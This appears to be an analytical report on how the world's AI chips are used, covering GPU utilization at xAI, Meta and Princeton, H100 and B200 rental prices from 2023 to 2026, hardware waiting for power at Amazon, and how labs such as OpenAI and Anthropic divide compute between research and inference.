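There is less evidence about the largest AI developers, and it comes mostly from leaks and company announcements. The best-known case is xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok. It had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs in the spring of 2026. The Information, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo, reported that their MFU had recently been about 11 percent. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reports that Michael Nicolls, xAI's president and the memo's author, called the company's training performance "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months.

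At an MFU of 11 percent, 500,000 GPUs do as much useful work as 55,000 running at full speed, compared with 200,000 at an MFU of 40 percent. xAI could therefore have increased its useful compute 3.6-fold without buying more chips if its engineers had matched its rivals' MFU.

Every xAI GPU could be claimed and busy all day at an MFU of 11 percent, if slow networks and poor software limit how much the GPUs calculate. Some coverage misread the number. Mujtaba, for example, treated it as the share of xAI's GPUs in use, which would leave almost 90 percent of them free for someone else.

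Comparing xAI's 11 percent directly with its rivals' 40 may also be unfair. Developers often quote MFU for a single training run, while an average over a whole fleet can include chips that are waiting between runs. A fleet in which users claim 70 percent of the chips, keep them busy 40 percent of the time, and get an MFU of 40 percent while they are busy also averages about 11 percent. If xAI's figure is such an average, its training software could be as good as its rivals'.

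Such pauses are hard to avoid in research. The Information describes training as "bursty", because researchers use many GPUs for an experiment and then need time to study the results and decide what to try next. A laboratory can smooth out the bursts by running many projects at once, but only if enough researchers have experiments ready.

The Information considers inference steadier, whereas Cast AI saw long idle periods between bursts of requests. Both can be right, because a chatbot with millions of users has smoother traffic than one company's internal assistant. Even popular services have gaps, though. On a small test system, Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Alibaba's Qwen models. GPUs with a model loaded but no requests to process accounted for 7 to 65 percent of the energy, depending on the pattern. The test used a fixed number of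 GPUs, so it left out the savings an operator could make by switching some to other work.

Meta's results show that a large training run can be much steadier once it is under way. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ohio cluster on which Meta trained its Muse Wonder models. It reports the cluster's goodput, roughly the share of time in which a job makes lasting progress. Goodput was more than 85 percent for pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and above 90 percent for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks.

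Those are good results for hardware that fails so often. Meta's runs were interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop roughly every 28 minutes. Goodput doesn't measure how fast the chips calculate while the job is progressing, so a goodput of 85 percent is consistent with Meta's reported MFU of 43 percent.

Keeping a large job running also requires idle chips. *Tens of Thousands of NVIDIA Accelerators Stand Idle in Meta's Supercluster* (ServerNews, 2026), citing The Register, reported that more than 11 percent of the GPUs in Prometheus had failed or were being held as spares. Since a fault in one server can stop an entire job, these spares may be worth more as a reserve than as extra capacity. A tenant could use them only if it agreed to give them up as soon as something broke.

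*Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that as little as 60 percent of the power in data centers goes to AI work, and that failures and restarts consume 10 percent. These shares of power don't translate directly into shares of chip time.

### How companies reuse idle time

A company that both serves customers and does research can move chips between the two as demand changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, described such a system in 2025. It used all of its serving machines during the day, when demand was high, and moved some of them to research and training at night. Over one 24-hour period in February 2025, its two main models occupied 278 eight-GPU machines at the peak and about 227 on average. If DeepSeek had kept all 278 ready all day, an average of about 410 GPUs, or 18 percent, would not have been needed to serve customers.

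This is unusually direct evidence that spare compute can reach AI research. No new customer has to rent the chips, and the laboratory's own managers decide how to use them. But the chips are free for only a few hours at a time, which is too short for a large training run.

Providers can also fill quiet hours by offering discounts to customers who are willing to wait. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a half-price service for batches of requests that it could complete at any time within 24 hours. A company that wants to summarize a million documents may not care when the results arrive that day, so the provider can run the job when fewer people are using its chatbot. This raises the busy rate, but the extra work is inference for customers, not research.

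Reinforcement learning is well suited to chips that are only temporarily free. Much of the work is running a model to produce many attempts at a task. This is inference, so it can run on machines that normally serve customers. If customers need a machine back, the laboratory loses only the unfinished attempts. Adjusting the model's weights afterward is harder to move between machines because it often needs many chips with fast links between them.

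Switching takes time because a borrowed machine has to load a different model and then reload the old one before customers return. If each switch takes 10 minutes, a six-hour lull provides 5 hours and 40 minutes of research, or 94 percent of the lull, while a 30-minute lull provides only 10 minutes. The machine also needs new weights whenever the laboratory updates the model in training, so short gaps are even less useful than this example suggests.

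Several jobs can also run on one chip at the same time. *Harvest* reports that ByteDance's MuxFlow raised GPU memory use from 42 to 48 percent this way, a modest gain for a large production cluster. Cast AI describes a much larger gain, with 25 to 75 GPUs doing work that had previously needed roughly 100. That example comes from a vendor's showcase, and the cluster had started with a separate GPU for every program.

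Sharing GPUs between customers and researchers can make customers wait longer. Lei and colleagues tested a system that packed requests onto fewer GPUs so that the others could stay idle. It saved energy but substantially increased response times. An operator who wanted to lend the idle GPUs to researchers would face a similar tradeoff between research and response times.

Nvidia built a program that shuts down jobs after a long period of inactivity and frees their GPUs for other jobs. Researchers can adjust the time limit, because some jobs have good reasons for long pauses. Nvidia also checks for jobs that request every GPU in a server but use only some of them, and cancels chains of follow-up jobs that nobody needs anymore.

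A developer that can't use all its chips can rent them to another company. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* covers startups that may have committed to more servers than they could use. xAI did this on a much larger scale when it leased its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, presented the deal as a move from 11 percent utilization to full capacity. A new tenant can bring more work and better software, but it too will run the chips well below their peak speed.

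### Claimed, busy and useful

The first step, putting spare chips to work, often fails after somebody has claimed the chips. At Princeton, people were queuing for GPUs, so counting only unclaimed chips would have made spare capacity look scarce. Lower prices do little to free claimed but idle GPUs, because their holders already have more than they use. These GPUs become available when holders share them, estimate their needs better or lose the right to keep idle ones.

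These findings are hard to extend to the leading laboratories. xAI has 500,000 GPUs, more than 1,500 times Princeton's 319, and a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on chips has more reason to hire people to keep them busy. The laboratories also choose what to publish. Meta reported goodput from training a model it was proud to release, and xAI's MFU became public only through a leak. Estimates of the world's idle compute would range from enormous, using Cast AI's 5 percent, to small, using Meta's 85 percent, but neither figure describes the whole stock of chips.

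Even perfect measurements of activity wouldn't show what the chips were being used for. At Princeton, the departments of chemistry and of chemical and biological engineering accounted for 61 percent of the reserved GPU time, and computer science for 5 percent. Some of the chemists may have been training neural networks and others simulating molecules.

A chip can also be busy with AI research that produces nothing new. In *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*, a summary of coverage by The Information, the blogger ypyl (2026) wrote that some teams reportedly reran completed tests to improve their usage figures. This second-hand report doesn't indicate how common the practice was. Rerunning a finished experiment would raise the allocation rate, the busy rate and even the MFU averaged over the fleet, because the chips would again perform all the operations that the model needs.

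## Rental prices and unused stock

GPU rental prices are public, while measurements inside clusters cover only the operators who publish them. A large surplus of working chips would push rents toward the running cost, which Spheron puts at 7 to 43 cents an hour for an H100. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a Chinese report on planned GPU futures, that compute can't be stored like oil or gold. An unsold hour is lost, so an owner gains little by waiting for a better price. A rent of several dollars an hour therefore suggests that few chips are both ready to run and free to rent.

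The inference is weaker for posted prices. Companies that rent out GPUs on demand, without a long commitment, usually set a price and rarely change it, as SemiAnalysis explains. When demand weakens, their machines go idle before the price falls, so a data center could be half empty for a while and still post a rent of $2.80. Negotiated contract prices are better evidence. Most of the GPU rental market runs on contracts of six months or longer, and the buyer and seller negotiate each price privately.

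### The rent of an H100 since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for both kinds of rental. Its index combines prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with a survey of contracts. The contract column in the table gives the price range for the middle half of one-year deals.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
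| First half of 2023 | no figure | no figure | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
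| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The middle of the one-year range fell by 44 percent, from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, GPU owners had far more unrented stock during that period and cut prices to keep their machines full before the next generation arrived. Under the economic argument, spare chips find users through such price cuts. But rents stayed far above the running cost. Even the lower end of the October 2025 range, $1.45, was more than three times Spheron's highest estimate of that cost. There was no large surplus of H100s that nobody wanted.

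Contract rents then rose by 38 percent in five months, to about $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand H100s had sold out in February. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the increase in GPU rents at about 30 percent for the year up to May. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that GPU supply "has gone to zero". They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in the market.

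The composite index hardly moved during the same five months despite the shortage, probably because it includes posted prices that providers were slow to raise.

Some of the increase came from the supply side. Memory prices were roughly four or five times what they had been a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning projects. Rental prices can therefore rise because fewer new chips are arriving, as well as because more people want them.

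H100 rents kept rising in the summer, though the sources disagree about the level. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the compute-trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 on September 7, up 22 percent from $2.69 a month earlier. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction index of $2.74 an hour with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised prices. The advertised median was 29 percent higher, a gap more than half the size of the spring's increase.

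### Newer chips

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, and its rental price is even harder to determine. Tunguz (2026), an investor, followed Ornn's index through the spring, and 정 gives the index's level in September. In *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, 龙 cites a separate index by the data company Silicon Data, taken from a Goldman Sachs note.

| Date in 2026 | Index | B200 rent per hour |
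|---|---|---|
| January (low) | Silicon Data | $4.29 |
| Early March | Ornn | $2.31 |
| March (record) | Silicon Data | $6.11 |
| April | SemiAnalysis | $3.68 |
| Late April | Ornn | $4.95 |
| September 7 | Ornn | $6.75 |
| October | Silicon Data | $6.01 |

Ornn and Silicon Data each publish an index of chip rental prices, and in March one index was more than twice as high as the other for the same chip. The indexes draw on different sellers and kinds of rental, so figures from one can't be used to continue a series from the other. Ornn's index nearly tripled in six months, while Silicon Data's rose 40 percent from January to October, when it was slightly below its March record. At the extreme, SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon sells spare capacity that it can take back at short notice.

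The latest prices are higher again. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on November 28 and its successor, the B300, at $10.85. These are "implied" prices and may not be comparable with the earlier ones, but they are far above the cost of electricity.

### Whether old chips still find renters

The H100, which went on sale in 2022, has so far kept its value well, although many investors expected it to lose value quickly once Blackwell chips arrived. The short seller Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their profits by overestimating how long AI chips stay useful. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing two- and three-year-old H100 contracts at the original rate, some of them through 2028. A B200 performs a little over twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 and, according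 to Ornn's September figures, cost about twice as much to rent, so each operation cost about the same on either chip.

According to 龙, Goldman's Rich Privorotsky said the A100, the generation before the H100, also still earns a considerable rent. But rental prices for the oldest chips have fallen. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers and sorts 17 GPU models into three groups by age. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median on-demand price of the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The middle group, which includes both the A100 and the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

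A posted price of $1.06 doesn't prove anybody pays it. The median also leaves out any chip its owner has unplugged, so it might not fall even as old chips disappear from the market. Still, providers would have little reason to keep advertising machines that nobody ever rented.

A shortage of electricity can leave old chips idle even when they rent for well above their running costs. Suppose a site has enough power for either 800 old chips that rent for $1 an hour or 500 new ones that rent for $5. If the owner already has the new chips in storage, switching raises the site's hourly income from $800 to $2,500. The old chips then go idle unless somebody with spare power buys them.

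### Chips sold but not yet running

Rental prices reflect only chips that are ready to run. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running at that point, which is the total sold by the end of the previous quarter. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running. So 20 to 40 percent of the AI compute sold by then may not have been running yet.

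Fast growth would produce a reserve this large even if every chip went into service on schedule. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025. If the stock grows steadily at that rate, a one-quarter delay between sale and service leaves about 24 percent of it waiting, and a two-quarter delay about 42 percent. If the stock grew by only 20 percent a year, a one-quarter delay would leave less than 5 percent waiting. The gap is mostly chips on their way into service, with new purchases replacing those that get installed, so its size is little evidence of whether buyers ordered too much.

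The length of the delay is uncertain. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in GPUs, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning income from hardware after delivery. By late 2025 it said the income began "within weeks". But Nvidia may record a sale before any cloud company receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a firm that builds them into servers, so some chips counted as sold are still in a factory.

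In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal emails in which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion more every month after that. Each rack is a cabinet of 72 Blackwell GPUs. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that some AWS sites had room for more racks but too little electricity to turn them on, so the racks went to intermediate warehouses. One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast for when the racks would be installed.

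Amazon used to take ownership of racks only once they reached a data center. Under a new procedure called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership and pays sooner. Its motive is the same as that of renters who hoard chips, because scarce hardware might otherwise go to another buyer.

A spokesperson told Business Insider that storing finished hardware near its destination was "best business practice". According to SecurityDog (2026), *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*, Amazon confirmed that it does this regularly but denied that it lacked a workable plan for installing the racks. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can have an overall plan while one of its teams can't tell when a particular shipment will get power.

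The reported figures are for deliveries, so they don't show how many racks are in storage at any one time, which also depends on how long each rack waits. At $3 billion a month, an average wait of two weeks would mean about $1.5 billion of hardware in warehouses, which would be ordinary logistics. An average wait of six months would mean $18 billion, which would be a serious loss of compute.

These racks need a lot of power, but not out of proportion to Amazon's size. If a rack costs about $4 million, $3 billion buys 750 racks, or 54,000 GPUs. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GPUs of this type, so Amazon would need roughly 110 more megawatts each month. It already operates 13,900 megawatts of data centers and has another 44,000 in development, according to Cleanview Research. Much of the difficulty seems to be getting each site ready on time. In West Texas, Amazon is so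 short of plumbers and electricians that it is paying to house workers for the two or three years a project takes. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs its AI infrastructure, said he had promised in 2023 that AWS would end its capacity shortage by 2027, but Amazon now expects demand to exceed capacity in that year too.

A data center's vacancy rate, the share of its floor area or power capacity that has no tenant, is a poor guide to how many more chips could run there. Compute Forecast's *The Data Center Spare Capacity Illusion Is Growing* (2026), an opinion piece without original measurements, argues that a hall can have unused megawatts and still be unable to host AI racks, because its cooling or wiring can't handle so much power in one spot. The AWS sites, by contrast, had floor space but no electricity. A low vacancy rate also doesn't show that chips are in use, since a tenant may lease a hall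 long before its servers arrive.

### How high rents and idle chips coexist

Suppose a market has 1,000 chips: 200 are in storage, 750 are held by companies that own them or rent them on long contracts, and 50 are available to new renters. If new renters want 60, the rent rises until enough of them give up. It rises just as much if the 750 chips are idle half the time, because their holders aren't offering them to anyone. Rents can therefore rise in months when Cast AI finds companies using 5 percent of their GPU capacity.

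GPUs became especially scarce for new renters in 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that customers with on-demand GPUs refused to give them up even after prices rose. AI laboratories renewed their contracts for H100s and H200s while also taking delivery of newer chips, so the older ones did not return to the market. High rents did make some rented chips available, since SemiAnalysis had heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts, but it gives no estimate of how common this was.

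Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and a large part of it for 2028, apart from a share that it always keeps for on-demand customers (凤凰网, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求*, 2026). A rack in an Amazon warehouse therefore probably has a customer waiting and will be used soon after it gets power, so the main loss is the delay. But an idle chip that a company has already claimed for its own cluster may stay idle for as long as the company keeps it.

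### What a rent leaves out

High rents are good evidence that idle compute gets rented if capacity is also sold out, but they are weak evidence that it goes into more capable AI systems, because a price index doesn't show what renters do with the chips.

Market participants give several explanations for the shortage. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the demand in early 2026 to coding agents and image and video generators, which use chips mostly for inference. It also mentioned fundraising by AI laboratories and noted that H100s remained good value for training. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight supply, but both companies use the chips they rent for research as well as for serving customers. Jassy described demand as a barbell, with AI laboratories at one end and businesses looking to save money, for example by automating customer service, at the other.

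Rising rents can even reduce research. A university group or startup with a fixed budget of $1 million could rent about 588,000 H100-hours at the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, it could rent about 426,000, or 28 percent fewer. If chatbot operators outbid it for the chips, the chips would be in use and the market would look healthier, but less compute would go to research.

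## Company accounts of where compute goes

The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each used for research, training and inference, on owned or rented chips. The last column of the table compares these estimates with a world total of 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold.

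| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the world total. With a two-quarter delay, the world total is about 12 million, and the five developers used about half of it.

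The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company disclosed that the data centers it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into compute by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips for each year. OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold over the two years, but its compute grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more calculations per watt. In a more tentative estimate from May 2026, Epoch AI cautioned that OpenAI's compute could be up to 30 percent lower if the disclosed figures include power for cooling and other building equipment.

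Anthropic's figure is less certain because some of the evidence comes from an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI, as a competitor, may not know the true number. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e at Amazon's campus in Indiana and rented many more chips elsewhere.

Microsoft and Amazon also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI doesn't count the chips used for this as part of the labs' compute because the labs don't control them. Including them would add very roughly 25 percent to each lab's compute, all of it used for inference.

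### What the other chips do

Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest of the world's compute, but it names some likely users. Smaller companies develop their own language models, and others run open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI for images, sound, biology and robotics also needs chips, as do recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees online.

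Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of around 4 million Nvidia H100 chips in operation. Its finance chief said about half of its computing capacity would go to Google Cloud in 2025, and the company expected just over half to go there in 2026. The cloud half includes compute for businesses that pay to use Google's Gemini models and for customers who run their own programs. Google DeepMind shares the other half with recommender systems and other internal uses. Epoch AI's median estimate is that DeepMind's models and research used about 40 percent of Google's running chips, including those that serve Gemini to cloud customers.

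The label "cloud" is a poor guide to how a chip is used. Anthropic rents chips from Google, so some of the compute that Google assigns to its cloud business trains a rival's models.

Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s, including chips it had bought but not yet installed. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 it split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems. Later that year, Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority and began renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the split may have changed.

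Recommender systems are a strong competing use for Meta's spare chips because they make so much money. They now use large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Meta credited AI recommendations with much of a 5 percent rise in the time people spent on Facebook and a 30 percent rise in the time they spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI thinks larger recommender systems could easily have added tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta's revenue. Extra chips used for recommendations do AI work but contribute little to a more capable general-purpose model.

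### Research and customers inside a laboratory

Laboratories rarely publish how they divide their own compute, so the evidence comes mostly from leaks and investor documents. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents the company showed investors that September. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would put research costs incurred in 2024 at $2 billion and total R&D costs, including training, at $5 billion. If the period was four years, the R&D total would be $7 billion.

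OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference, according to reported figures. Epoch AI took Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports, and that of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from documents published for their January 2026 IPOs.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
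| OpenAI, 2025 | no exact figure | no exact figure | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most of the world's AI compute was going to inference. The table is consistent with that, because these developers focus much more on research than the companies that use the rest of the chips. A developer with few customers, such as Z.ai, also has little use for its compute besides research.

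Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's spending on inference compute indirectly, from its profit margin. Anthropic reportedly kept 40 percent of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI assumed the other 60 percent all went to inference compute. If some of it paid for other things, such as customer support, the R&D share would be higher.

Anthropic published more recent figures in October 2026 in its prospectus, the document US companies must file before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported an estimate that less than a third of this expense went to serving customers.

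A third of the total is just under $3 billion, or 18 percent of Anthropic's revenue of $16.286 billion for the six months. Epoch AI estimates that inference took 60 percent of revenue in 2025. Either Anthropic's models became much cheaper to run relative to what customers pay, or the two figures define the cost of serving customers differently, or both. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research though its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year, so strong customer demand doesn't always displace research.

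### Final runs and experiments

Most R&D compute goes to work other than the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the share of final training runs at 9.6 percent for OpenAI, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. These shares are similar even though OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in the period studied, while the two Chinese companies spent $216 million and $141 million.

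The R&D totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share-sale documents. Neither company published the cost of each training run, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of operations:

cost = training FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Both companies probably trained on chips such as Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Suppose a run takes 10^25 FLOP on H800s at an MFU of 25 percent. Each chip performs about 9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour, so the run needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour. An MFU of 15 percent and a price of $3 would raise the cost to $56 million, while an MFU of 35 percent and a price of $1.50 would lower it to $12 million. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing values at random from such ranges. They also compared each company's spending with the models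 it released one quarter later, because a company pays for the compute before the model comes out.

A single model can change the result considerably. MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02, for example, could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models would reduce MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments used to develop them.

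OpenAI's share depends mostly on the cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all of OpenAI's final training runs in the period.

The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because researchers stop to fix errors or wait between jobs. Suppose final runs take 10 percent of the R&D compute spending and reach an MFU of 40 percent, while other R&D work averages 20 percent. Final runs would then account for about 18 percent of the FLOP.

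Even so, the final run is the smaller part. Before training a large model, a company has to test ideas at several scales, because an idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one. Suppose a final run costs $100 million. Testing 40 ideas at 1 percent of that scale costs $40 million, testing the best eight at 10 percent costs $80 million, and two rehearsals at half scale cost $100 million. The final run is then less than a third of the total, before counting the cost of generating training data and of training models the company decided not to release.

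Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. They can read published research, or train on answers from a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. MiniMax fits this explanation, since it has the highest final-run share of the three and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

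An extra chip in a laboratory's research division is more likely to run an experiment than to make the next final training run bigger. This makes spare compute easier to absorb, since many experiments need only a few hundred chips for a few days. But the effect on capability is less predictable, because it depends on whether the experiment leads to a useful idea. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, yet it probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used to train GPT-4.5.

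### What companies say they would do with a surplus

On Meta's earnings call in October 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence took longer to arrive than he hoped, Meta would use any compute its frontier AI work didn't need in its core business, which could profitably use much more than it had. In the worst case, he said, Meta would build more slowly until it could use the capacity it already had. At Meta's annual meeting in 2026, he said the company would also be willing to rent out excess capacity, as xAI was already doing with Anthropic.

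These are statements of intent, and Zuckerberg made them to shareholders worried about wasted money. Even so, none of these plans puts the surplus into frontier research. The chips would be used to recommend videos, serve another company's customers or, if that company was a laboratory, do its research.

Zuckerberg was describing a surplus that would appear because frontier AI fell short of Meta's expectations, when it would make little sense to spend more on it. A surplus could also appear because a data center opens early or new software reduces the compute needed for inference. Meta's researchers might then have many promising experiments waiting for chips, and it is hard to tell from his remarks who would get the spare ones.

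Anthropic could have surplus compute if customers buy less than it expects. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's purchase commitments and leases for compute and other needs at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic would owe much of that money even if demand fell. Using the chips for research would then cost little extra only if Anthropic couldn't sublet them. The company would also have less revenue to pay its researchers.

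Anthropic could easily reassign spare chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that the company spent years developing to match its workloads to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The prospectus also stresses the company's need for "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" to develop and serve models. That need is a reason to expect Anthropic to find a use for spare chips, but it doesn't show which use would come first.

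### How long laboratories can outgrow the industry

Companies installed 2.7 times as much new AI compute in 2025 as in 2024, and the world's total stock tripled. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected growth to continue at a similar pace. Spending by the largest cloud companies was rising about 70 percent a year, and chips were becoming about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends imply that companies would install about 2.2 times as much new compute each year as the year before (1.7 × 1.3).

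The leading laboratories have grown faster. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of the recent increase reflects higher prices, though. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

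Laboratories can grow faster than the industry only while there are other users to take chips from. Epoch AI illustrates this with two laboratories that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

It passes 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent within five years. If all five leading developers grew this fast from their 38 percent share, they would reach 80 percent in less than three years. In either case, their growth would soon have to slow to the rate at which the industry adds chips, unless the industry began adding chips faster.

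Epoch AI calculates that once the laboratories have run out of room, continuing to quadruple their compute every year would require total spending on AI infrastructure to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading laboratories. But even if a company can finance its next few data centers, the whole industry may not be able to double its spending every year.

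The rapid growth of a laboratory is also weak evidence that idle compute gets used for research. When OpenAI or Anthropic raises its share of the world's chips, it mostly gets new chips that another company would have bought or rented. Those chips would probably have been in use anyway, perhaps for recommending videos. Research then gains compute because the laboratory outbids other users, even if the number of idle chips stays the same.

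### Average shares and the next chip

Together, these accounts give a rough estimate of how the world's AI compute is used. If the five leading developers used 38 percent of the world's running compute and devoted half of that to R&D, their research used about 19 percent of the total. If final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of that research compute, those runs used 2 to 4 percent of the world's total.

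But these are averages over all the chips, and the effect of spare compute depends on how additional chips are used. A laboratory that divides its compute evenly between research and customers won't necessarily divide its next 1,000 chips the same way, because it will put each one where it adds the most value.

OpenAI's spending shows how much R&D's share of additional compute spending can differ from its average share. The company's compute bill rose from about $6.8 billion in 2024 to a reported $16 billion in 2025. R&D accounted for 74 percent of the 2024 bill, or about $5 billion. If it accounted for half of the 2025 bill, R&D spending rose by $3 billion to $8 billion, which is only about a third of the additional money. Using the 2024 share to predict that increase would have overestimated it by more than a factor of two.

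Anthropic, by contrast, seems to have shifted its compute spending toward research. At the rate of the first half of 2026, it would spend $17.9 billion on compute in a year, $11.1 billion more than in 2025. If all the spending that didn't serve customers went to R&D, research received at least 70 percent of the increase, compared with an average of 60 percent of compute spending in 2025. The calculation combines press reports with a prospectus that may use different categories, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

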